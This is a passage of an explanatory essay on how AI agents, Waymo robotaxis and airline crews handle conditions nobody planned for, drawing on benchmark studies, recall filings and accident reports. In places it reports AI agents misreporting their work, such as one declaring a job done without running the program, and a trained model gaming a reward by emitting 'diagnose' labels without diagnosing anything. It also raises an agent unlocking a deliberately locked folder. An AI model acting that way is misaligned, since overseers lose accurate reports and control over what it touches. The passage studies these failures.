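Singh and colleagues ran seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each task. On Endless Terminals, average success fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the altered ones. On TB-Lite, it fell from 63.6% to 37.6%. The smallest drop was on Terminal-Bench 2, from 56.2% to 39.8%. The table gives the results for Endless Terminals, and its last column divides the drop by the original success rate.

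| Model | Original | Altered | Gap (points) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |

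Success on the original tasks is a poor guide to success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five points before the change but trails it by twelve afterwards. The drop in points can also understate a weak model's decline, because the model has fewer successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 fell 14.3 points from 21.1%, losing two thirds of its successes, while Kimi-2.6 fell 12.4 points from 73.8%, losing a sixth.

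GPT-5.5's figures are hard to interpret because it built the test. The pipeline drops every altered task that GPT-5.5 failed in all eight attempts, so its 74.5% figure would probably be lower on an unfiltered set. But the changes target assumptions that GPT-5.5 made, which could put it at a disadvantage. The other models ran into the altered component in more than 90% of their attempts, so the changes affected them too.

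The study has no human baseline. A system administrator would surely fail some of these tasks as well, and nobody knows how many.

Most of the changes are fairly ordinary. One altered task stores log files in UTF-16, an encoding that puts an extra zero byte beside each letter, so a plain search for "ERROR" finds nothing. Another adds a second header line in the middle of a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice. UTF-16 and read-only folders must have appeared many times in the models' training text, so the models had the knowledge they needed but had to work out that it applied.

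### Where the runs go wrong

When the instructions disclosed the change, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap (range 59.2% to 82.1%). So most of the loss comes from having to discover the change during the task, and the rest comes from the difficulty of working around a known change. The recovery figure probably slightly overstates the effect of discovery, since an agent told beforehand also saves some of its 32 turns per task.

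To see where discovery fails, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs on the altered Endless Terminals tasks and mark how far each one got. An agent has recognised the change if it treats the evidence as unexpected, diagnosed it if it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and revised its strategy if a new method gets past the obstacle.

| | Recognised | Diagnosed | Revised |
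|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong as often as GPT-5.5 did, but it often made no further progress. It repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. In one task, a script blocks nohup, a common command for starting a program in the background. An agent that reads the error log can start the program without nohup. GPT-5.4-mini did this in one run, but in another it kept trying variations of the blocked command until it failed the task.

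Comparing GPT-5.5 with Grok-4.20 isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning. More reasoning often helps. Raising GPT-5.4-mini from low to high effort increased its success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, though Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and did about as well as GPT-5.5 on these altered tasks, so reasoning can't fully explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20.

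The researchers conclude that agents often see evidence of a change but fail to diagnose it. That describes Grok-4.20 well, but GPT-5.5 nearly always diagnosed a change and revised its strategy once it had recognised one. Most of GPT-5.5's losses came from the one-fifth of runs in which it never recognised that anything was unusual.

In one failed run on TB-Lite, GPT-5.5 noticed a problem but missed its cause, and in another it missed the problem itself. In the first, it searched UTF-16 logs for errors, warnings and information messages and found none. It thought the zeros were suspicious and repeated the search, but still reported that the logs contained none of the words. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini looked at the raw bytes and got the right counts. The second task was to build a login service on a computer that somebody had set to look for a database file that didn't exist. The program built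 but could not start. In one run GPT-5.5 launched it, read the error and fixed the problem. In the failed run, it confirmed that the program file existed and declared the job done without launching it.

A blocked command produces an error message, but the logs and the login service produced ordinary-looking output, so the agent could discover the problem only by checking something that seemed fine.

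### What training changes

Singh and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. The method they mainly used, GRPO, has the model attempt each task 16 times and makes the more successful attempts more likely. A second method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. Each training set had 8,000 tasks, with none altered in the ordinary set and half altered in the others. The table shows success on Endless Terminals tasks that were not in the training data.

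| Training | Original | Altered | Gap (points) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO, half altered | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| The same, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

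Ordinary GRPO training improved the model's performance but did not make it less dependent on its assumptions. When one of those assumptions failed, it still lost four fifths of its successes. Training on altered environments more than doubled its success on altered tasks, with almost no loss of performance on the original ones. ECHO's result is interesting because it used only ordinary tasks. An agent that has learned to predict the terminal's output may be better at noticing when the output is wrong, which is how the prediction-based detectors on robots work.

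For the last row, the model also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, but the reward still depended only on whether it completed the task. Additional rewards for certain patterns of labels and commands gave disappointing results. With one such reward, the share of failed commands that the model soon followed with a diagnosis or a revision rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but success on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The model had learned to produce the label "diagnose" much more often without a matching improvement in its ability to diagnose failures.

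These gains are real, but some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the kinds of changes AGNI makes to a computer, because the same pipeline generated both the training changes and the test changes. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, success on altered tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. That is hardly enough to show that the model would cope with a kind of change that no training pipeline produces.

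### Ignoring a welcome surprise

An unexpected observation can also help an agent. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, then counted how often agents saw the solution and how often they opened or ran it.

On Terminal-Bench, agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs and used it in 37–50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks with email, calendars and the like, the help page listed a command with the description "returns the complete solution to this task". Agents saw that description in more than 90% of runs and used the command in fewer than 7%. On a set of software bugs, giving the solution file a name ending in READ_THIS_FIRST worked no better than giving it a plain name.

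A second model checked the agents' reasoning and found no case where an agent had avoided the solution out of suspicion, and few where an agent wrote that it preferred its own approach. Usually the reasoning didn't mention the solution, or mentioned it only in passing. The agents may still have been careful, since an answer left in the open could be a trap, or using it could be cheating. Training may have taught models to pass over such files without comment, which their written reasoning would not show.

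Engländer and colleagues inserted a message just after the agent first saw the solution, asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%. This message works only if somebody already knows when the agent has made the important observation. A standing instruction to reflect after every command added barely one percentage point to a prompt that already told the agent to explore.

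The researchers suspect that training is the cause. In the expert runs that agents learn from, a command nearly always returns what the expert was looking for, so agents learn to fetch information but not to notice when it is unexpected. This explanation fits the poor results of ordinary GRPO training. However, the researchers' three attempts to train the habit away failed, and they did not test any of the strongest models of 2026.

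### A puzzle that keeps changing

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five models play a grid game in which many things go wrong at once. The player must collect three keys and open a door, but it sees only the five-by-five area around itself, and some of what it sees is false. Every 25 steps, the "weather" may change how reliably its moves work. Every 50 steps, the game moves the player to another square. After 100 steps, the player's abilities can deteriorate. Hazards spread, and certain tiles follow a rule that the player has to discover by trying them.

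Four of the models won between 22% and 50% of their games, depending on the size of the grid. The fifth, Qwen3, won one game out of 150.

These poor results are weaker evidence about unannounced change than they appear. The model's prompt includes a warning that the world may change over time, and the main results include no undisturbed version of the same games for comparison, so they don't show how much the changes lowered performance. It is also unclear how well a perfect player would do. By default, the board has only two keys in plain view, and the player must get the third from a hidden cell or from one of two rule tiles, each of which yields a key at most half the time. If each tile works only once, a perfect player on a board without hidden cells would lose a quarter of its games.

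Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress that the models' ranking changed with grid size. But with 50 games per size, a win rate near 40% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, enough to reorder the four leading models by chance. They also found that a disturbance sometimes helped. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game in which it was moved every ten steps, perhaps because the moves showed it more of the board, but that result comes from five games.

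### Games without instructions

The most dramatic recent progress has come on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence. According to the foundation's paper on the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls. Nobody explains what the controls do, what the objects are or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

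The designers tried to make every game new. As a practical check, they considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. If people typically need $h$ actions for a level and the player needs $a$, the level earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap. A player that needs twice as many actions as people do therefore gets a quarter of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. Reasoning between actions costs nothing. People can solve all of the games, though not every person solves every game, and $h$ is the median for those who completed the level.

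In March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same type of conditions and 99.9% under more favourable ones. Changes to the scoring rules explain very little of this increase. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that in April ARC Prize began comparing AI systems with the median person instead of the second-best, and that the human action counts for fifteen revised games rose by 11.3% in total. That would raise a given run's score by about a quarter, from 0.50% to roughly 0.62%.

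### Why the harness matters

Astra's two scores come from the same model in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls the model's input, memory and tools. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the benchmark leaves many harness design choices open. For example, a harness can show the model a picture of the grid or only a list of what changed since the last move.

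ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. An agent that has worked out what a lever does must write it down or work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best score in the Standard harness. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already shown the same pattern. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that, with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol solved all six levels of a game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the official harness.

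Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news stories did, is therefore misleading. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW explains that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and admits to having made the same comparison. Progress over time should be measured in the Standard harness, where the rise to 62.7% is already large.

The higher score may be more relevant to what a machine can do. A company that uses an agent will give it a memory, and the people who set the human baseline remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. Memory matters particularly when an assumption fails, because an agent that can't remember what it has tried is likely to try it again. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's players received a short list of their previous moves and a log of recent events but couldn't take notes, so the harness may explain part of their poor performance.

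### Brittle or improving fast

On the optimistic side, ARC Prize reports that Astra, in the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, calls this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own. In a separate trial where it could run code, it built a small model of one maze game and a program that checked the model's predictions against what happened on the screen. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, argues that current agents explore by varying their guesses, without updating a predictive model. Astra's behaviour in the maze game looks like a counterexample.

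But ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether an agent notices that one of its expectations has failed, the step at which GPT-5.5 lost most of its runs. Players get no instructions, so they have reason to experiment from the first move. An agent doing a familiar job on a familiar-looking computer has expectations that are nearly always right, and it is not told which one has just failed. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

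It is also unclear how new the games were to Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can train a model on millions of generated puzzles that resemble a test, and says this appears to have happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code in its reasoning without having been told it. The scored ARC-AGI-3 games are not public, but 25 others are, and the format has been known since March. Nothing in the published results shows that Astra's developers trained it on such puzzles. If they did, they anticipated the type of game, and Astra's score would be weaker evidence of how it handles conditions nobody anticipated.

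The evidence for calling agents "brittle" is dated. Singh and colleagues tested a version of GPT-5.5 from April 2026, and the two other studies of agents used older or smaller models. "Brittle" is a fair word for GPT-OSS-120B, which lost 63% of its successes to a single change, but it is too strong for GPT-5.5, which lost 23%.

Agents have clearly become much better at learning unfamiliar rules when they know the rules are unfamiliar. It is unknown whether they have improved as much at noticing that a familiar rule no longer holds, because no comparable series of results exists. Testing newer models and people on the same tasks, altered to break the models' own assumptions, would give a much better answer.

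Silent failures are a problem for plans that rely on agents to ask for help. An agent whose commands keep being blocked can tell its user that it is stuck, but the agent that searched the UTF-16 logs concluded that its zeros were correct and would have told its user there were no errors. Successes also need careful interpretation, because the grader checks only whether the task is complete. It would pass an agent that restored write access to a folder somebody had locked on purpose.

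## Driverless cars on public roads

Researchers chose every change in those agent tests, but a driverless car on a public road has to deal with whatever the weather, the police and the road crews produce that day. The best-documented case is Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. When Waymo recalls its software, it has to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, so outsiders can read the company's own account of what went wrong. Such a recall is usually a software update that doesn't require returning the cars to a factory.

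### The average record

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver. Waymo lists 81 million of those miles in Phoenix, 67 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 52 million in Los Angeles, 16 million in Austin and 5 million in Atlanta. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. Crashes with any reported injury were also down 82%, according to the company's June announcement, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). All these comparisons include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

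Waymo computed the figures itself. It takes the rate at which people crash in the areas where its cars operate, works out how many crashes people would have had over the same distance, and compares that with its own count. The 94% corresponds to 47 fewer serious crashes, so the benchmark must have predicted about 50 and the cars must have had about three:

$$1 - \frac{3}{50} = 0.94.$$

With only three serious crashes, Waymo may have been lucky. But a rate that averaged 8.8 such crashes over this distance would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Even that rate would be about 82% below the benchmark, so luck can't explain the difference. The distance is too short for a useful comparison of deaths, because at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 220 million miles of human driving would lead to only 2.4.

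A peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* supports the general picture. According to Waymo's summary, the paper covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were each 82% less frequent. Waymo also publishes data files that other researchers can use to repeat its calculations, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

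Some safety advocates nevertheless call the data incomplete, according to Hawkins in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Analysts also object that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo says its human benchmarks are for surface streets, which exclude freeways. It began driverless rides on California's freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways.

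A growing fleet can also have more crashes while each car becomes safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. The newspaper's analysis of federal data showed that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

### What a remote worker can do

A Waymo car has no driver to take over, so if it can't continue, it has to reach a safe stop by itself. It can also request remote assistance by sending a worker live views from its cameras and a question, such as whether a row of cones closes the lane. The worker can answer or suggest a path, but the software still does the steering and braking, and it can reject the suggestion.

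Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The signal between car and worker typically took a quarter of a second or less. A person needs much longer than that to take in an unfamiliar street scene, so remote assistance mainly helps cars that have stopped or can safely do so.

It also depends on the car asking. If the software doesn't register that anything is wrong, the worker may never see the scene.

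Sometimes the remote worker assisting a driverless car can't solve the problem either. In August 2025, a grass fire broke out beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, and the California Highway Patrol directed traffic to reverse along the freeway, which a Waymo car could not do. According to Machine Herald (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, a remote worker called 911, and an officer then spent about 30 minutes moving the car to a car park. The worker presumably understood the situation but could not send any answer that would make the car reverse.

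### Stopping for school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software stopped its cars for school buses, but its designers had also programmed it not to hold up priority vehicles, which include buses. In August 2025, the company released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software could wrongly classify a car waiting at a school bus as being in the way, and make it drive on to clear the road.

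The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo later linked 12 police citations to the fault. There were no collisions. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

A stopped school bus is one of the most foreseeable road hazards. The designers had prepared a response to it, and another for when the car was blocking a bus. Each was sensible alone, but the new prediction method made the second override the first.

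The update didn't end the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed it. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the failure, since the fault had gone uncorrected for about two months and the fix had been in place for a year, but a successful fix would have left few violations.

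At least one of the later violations began with a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that a car in Austin had sent a remote worker a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus. The system had detected uncertainty and referred the question to a human, as advocates of human backup would want, and the worker made the mistake despite knowing what a school bus was.

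### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the shutdown of Waymo robotaxis that day among the company's known failures.

The designers had prepared for dark traffic lights by programming the cars to treat them as four-way stops, as human drivers should. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the outage. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, and the cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

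A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each request takes a worker one minute. Seventy workers can then answer 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 for each of 3,000 cars. If 1,000 cars in one city each send a request every ten minutes, 6,000 arrive every hour, and the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour even if no car in any other city needs help. After two hours, 3,600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits over 50 minutes for a worker. In practice, the queue would grow more slowly, because a car standing still while it waits for an answer would not send another request.

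One worker for 43 cars is enough as long as the cars have problems at different times and for different reasons. A power cut, an earthquake or a flood causes the same problem for all of them at once. People who argue for leaving unforeseen conditions to humans seldom mention this, because they usually imagine one operator with one machine.

The company responded to the shortage of workers by shifting some of their judgment to the cars. It announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It could instead have hired enough workers for the worst day and paid most of them to sit idle on the others.

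### Help from the police

When neither the software nor the remote workers can move a car, someone nearby has to do it. In February 2026, according to Machine Herald's summary, a Waymo drove into an active crime scene in Atlanta and a first responder had to disengage it. In late March, a police officer in Nashville got into a stalled robotaxi and drove it out of an intersection.

Relying on bystanders works well enough when a passer-by frees a delivery robot from a kerb, but at a crime scene or a grass fire the bystanders are officers with urgent work to do. Waymo's crash figures don't include the half hour lost on Interstate 280.

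### Floods, cones and hand signals

In the spring of 2026, the failures occurred on faster roads. Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable, but on higher-speed roads they might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). So the cars managed the first step of coping, and perhaps the second, but responded inadequately. As a stopgap, Waymo changed its maps and tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate. All affected cars had this update by 20 April, according to NHTSA. But in May the company had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because robotaxis were entering flooded streets.

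Waymo's cars had more trouble with construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for a closed ramp into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved how its cars handled closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into a construction zone. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software either did not recognise the construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

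Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée that month when it drove through a construction zone. He told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. The passengers could see what was wrong, but they had no way to drive the car.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides again and recalled 3,871 cars in June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. The company also made remote workers better able to help a car that had already entered a construction zone. Freeway rides resumed from 25 June.

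Police officers directing traffic by hand caused a different problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May, based on Waymo's recall filing. A robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* page may concern the same crash. It records that a Waymo in Austin that month moved off at a police-controlled junction once the cross traffic had cleared. The car was travelling at 8 miles per hour, and no injuries were reported.

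A human driver knows that a police officer's order still applies when a lorry blocks the officer from view. The car's cameras had captured the officer's signal a few seconds earlier. Waymo completed an update to address this on 6 November.

### November 2026

By then the freeway problem had returned, with eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. According to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and three days later three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

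Also on 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind the Highway Patrol during a traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars zigzag slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while somebody clears the road ahead. The Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. According to Auto.cz's Czech report *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech*, the car treated the police vehicle simply as an obstacle. Officers blocked the car until it stopped trying to pass, and said they had no contact with Waymo before or after.

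A traffic break can be new to a human driver too. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that he had never heard of one when he moved to California. The first one he met confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that an officer swerving with lights flashing probably didn't want him to speed up. This is what Cummings means by top-down reasoning. Hogan had no rule for traffic breaks, so he used a general expectation about police officers. He adds that any other driver would do the same, but his one experience can't show that, and some people do ignore the police.

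On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, for both passenger service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The same day, Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). It continued freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel.

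On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Each appears to cover the company's entire fleet of 4,488 cars. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the closed-lane recall still had no final remedy. As an interim measure, Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways, and the state had not announced an end to its ban.

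### Which kind of edge case each one was

The table sorts Waymo's failures into conditions nobody thought of, familiar conditions in an untested form, and known conditions the designers left out. The last column is partly guesswork, because the recall reports describe what the software did but rarely what its designers had considered.

| Failure | Where the software went wrong | Who dealt with it at the time | Likely kind |
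|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing away from a fire, August 2025 | Could not carry out the manoeuvre | A police officer | Known but left out, or never considered |
| School buses, from September 2025 | Treated itself as blocking the bus | Nobody | Familiar condition, untested combination |
| Blackout, December 2025 | Asked for confirmation too often | Remote workers, after delays | Familiar condition, unplanned demand for people |
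| Flooded roads, spring 2026 | Slowed but might not stop | Managers, by restricting service | Familiar condition, inadequate response |
| Construction zones, April to November 2026 | Missed closures or ranked other hazards above them | Managers, then the state | Familiar condition in unhandled forms |
| Officer hidden from view, May 2026 | Treated the intersection as clear | Nobody, and the car crashed | Familiar condition in an unhandled form |
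| Traffic break, November 2026 | Treated police cars as an obstacle | Police officers | Familiar to police, possibly new to the designers |

Almost all of these conditions were foreseeable. Every driving school covers school buses, roadworks and police officers. The blackout is the most interesting case because the designers had foreseen each part of it. They knew that traffic lights fail, that cars would send queries about them, and that workers would need time to answer. But they apparently had not planned for all the cars in a district sending queries at once, a problem that a designer would not find by examining how one car behaves at one dark junction.

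The list is also a biased sample, for the same reason as accident reviews. If a Waymo encounters something its designers never imagined and drives round it without trouble, nobody files a recall report. The list therefore can't show how often the cars cope with new conditions, only that a car can still fail in conditions its designers knew well.

### Safer on average, worse in some situations

Driverless cars can have 94% fewer serious crashes and still drive into roadworks that almost any sober adult would avoid, because strange conditions make up such a tiny share of the miles that they barely affect the average.

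| Condition | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 4 | 0.7 |
| Strange | 0.1% | 8 | 80 |
| All | 100% | 4.004 | 0.779 |

This robotaxi is ten times as dangerous as a person in strange conditions, but it still has 81% fewer crashes overall. To lose that advantage, it would have to crash about 3,300 times per million miles driven in strange conditions, over 400 times the human rate. People cause most of their crashes in ordinary conditions, through drink, tiredness or inattention, so a machine that avoids those mistakes prevents far more crashes than it causes by misreading something unusual, such as a row of cones.

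Waymo concludes that its cars make roads safer. This is well supported on surface streets. By the company's figures, human drivers covering the same distance would have had one additional serious crash for every 4.7 million miles. Taking the cars off city streets because of their strange failures would mean accepting the injuries from those crashes. This argument doesn't apply to the freeway ban, because the published benchmark doesn't cover freeways.

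Regulators have good reasons for drawing a different conclusion from the same record. One is that a rare danger can take a long time to show up in crash counts. Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt in the recent freeway incidents, and its recall filing lists 11 closed-lane incidents without a collision. But if each such incident had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, and the incidents were independent, there would still be a 5% chance of 11 in a row without one. A clean record this short is compatible with a risk that no road crew would accept. The crew also depends on drivers respecting the cones, and as Hogan observes, the danger is that a car may drive down a road that the police or the workers believe they have closed.

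Another reason is that cars with the same software share the same flaws, so they fail together. When a person misreads a closure, the next driver may well read it correctly, but seven of the cars entered the works on 18 May. Shared software also makes repairs easier, since Waymo could install its June update on every affected car within two weeks, whereas nobody can update all human drivers. Hogan is optimistic for this reason, and expects the company to work through the remaining situations "recall by recall".

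The construction zones are the main evidence against his optimism. In June 2024, a police officer in Phoenix pulled over a Waymo that was driving in an oncoming lane, apparently because construction signs had confused it, according to TechYes. Waymo made a first set of improvements after the April incidents, issued a recall after the May incidents, and released another update after the October incidents, but three more cars ended up among the cones on 9 November. Each repair may have worked for the closures that prompted it, but road crews don't arrange their cones identically every night, and the software evidently had not learned what the closures had in common. However, Waymo was expanding its service during these months, and without a count of the closures its cars handled correctly, nobody outside the company can tell whether the failure rate rose or fell.

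That count would also help the state decide what to demand. ABC News reports in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) that before the cars return to the freeway, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". The company can test its cars on a thousand arrangements of cones and on every manoeuvre the Highway Patrol uses, but neither Waymo nor the department can list all the "other roadway situations".

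## How people perform in events nobody planned for

Nobody has ever listed those situations for human drivers either. California licenses people on the assumption that they will work out what to do. Aviation is the easiest place to check whether people do, because investigators reconstruct what a crew knew and did minute by minute, sometimes second by second.

### United 232: steering with the engines

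On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 with 296 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet when the crew heard a loud bang. A disk in the tail engine had burst. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), fragments cut the lines of two hydraulic systems, and the burst tore away parts of the third. Without hydraulics, the pilots' control columns had no effect on the aircraft.

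The flight engineer was going through the engine shutdown checklist when he saw that the hydraulic gauges read zero. The aircraft had begun a descending turn to the right, and the first officer said he couldn't control it. The captain took over and got no response either. He then reduced the left engine's thrust, so the right engine pushed its side of the aircraft forward and the wings leveled. The crew also tried a backup hydraulic pump, which didn't help.

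The crew had no procedure for losing all three hydraulic systems. The closest exercise in their training was the loss of two, with the third still moving the controls. The manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had all considered a total loss too unlikely to need a procedure. The designers had therefore left out a known condition, as with the flood in the robot's factory yard, but it was as new to the people in the cockpit as one nobody had thought of.

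Thirteen minutes after the bang, the captain accepted an offer of help from Dennis Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor who had been sitting in first class. Fitch inspected the wings from the cabin, then took over the throttles. He said in later interviews that he had tried flying on throttles alone in a simulator after a Japanese airliner lost its hydraulics in 1985. He needed a hand for each lever because the two engines required different amounts of thrust. The aircraft pitched up and down in a cycle of about a minute, and he had to damp this motion with the same two levers that kept the wings level. The crew also reached the airline's maintenance specialists, who had no useful advice.

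Air traffic controllers guided the aircraft to Sioux City, Iowa. It lined up with a closed 6,600-foot runway instead of the intended 9,000-foot one, and the captain continued because left turns were so difficult. Forty-four minutes after the engine failed, the aircraft reached the start of the runway, slightly left of the centreline. But it was flying at about 215 knots and sinking at 1,620 feet per minute, and the right wing had dropped just before touchdown. The aircraft broke up and burned. The crash killed 111 people, and another passenger died of injuries a month later. The other 184 survived.

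During the investigation, other DC-10 pilots, including airline captains, instructors and test pilots, flew the same failure in a simulator. They could control the speed, touchdown point, direction or rate of descent separately, but found it virtually impossible to control all four at once. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway, that training would not have helped, and that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations". If that is right, the crew's improvisation could not have prevented the crash, but it got the aircraft to an airport, where 184 people survived.

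### Qantas 32: a checklist for every part of the problem

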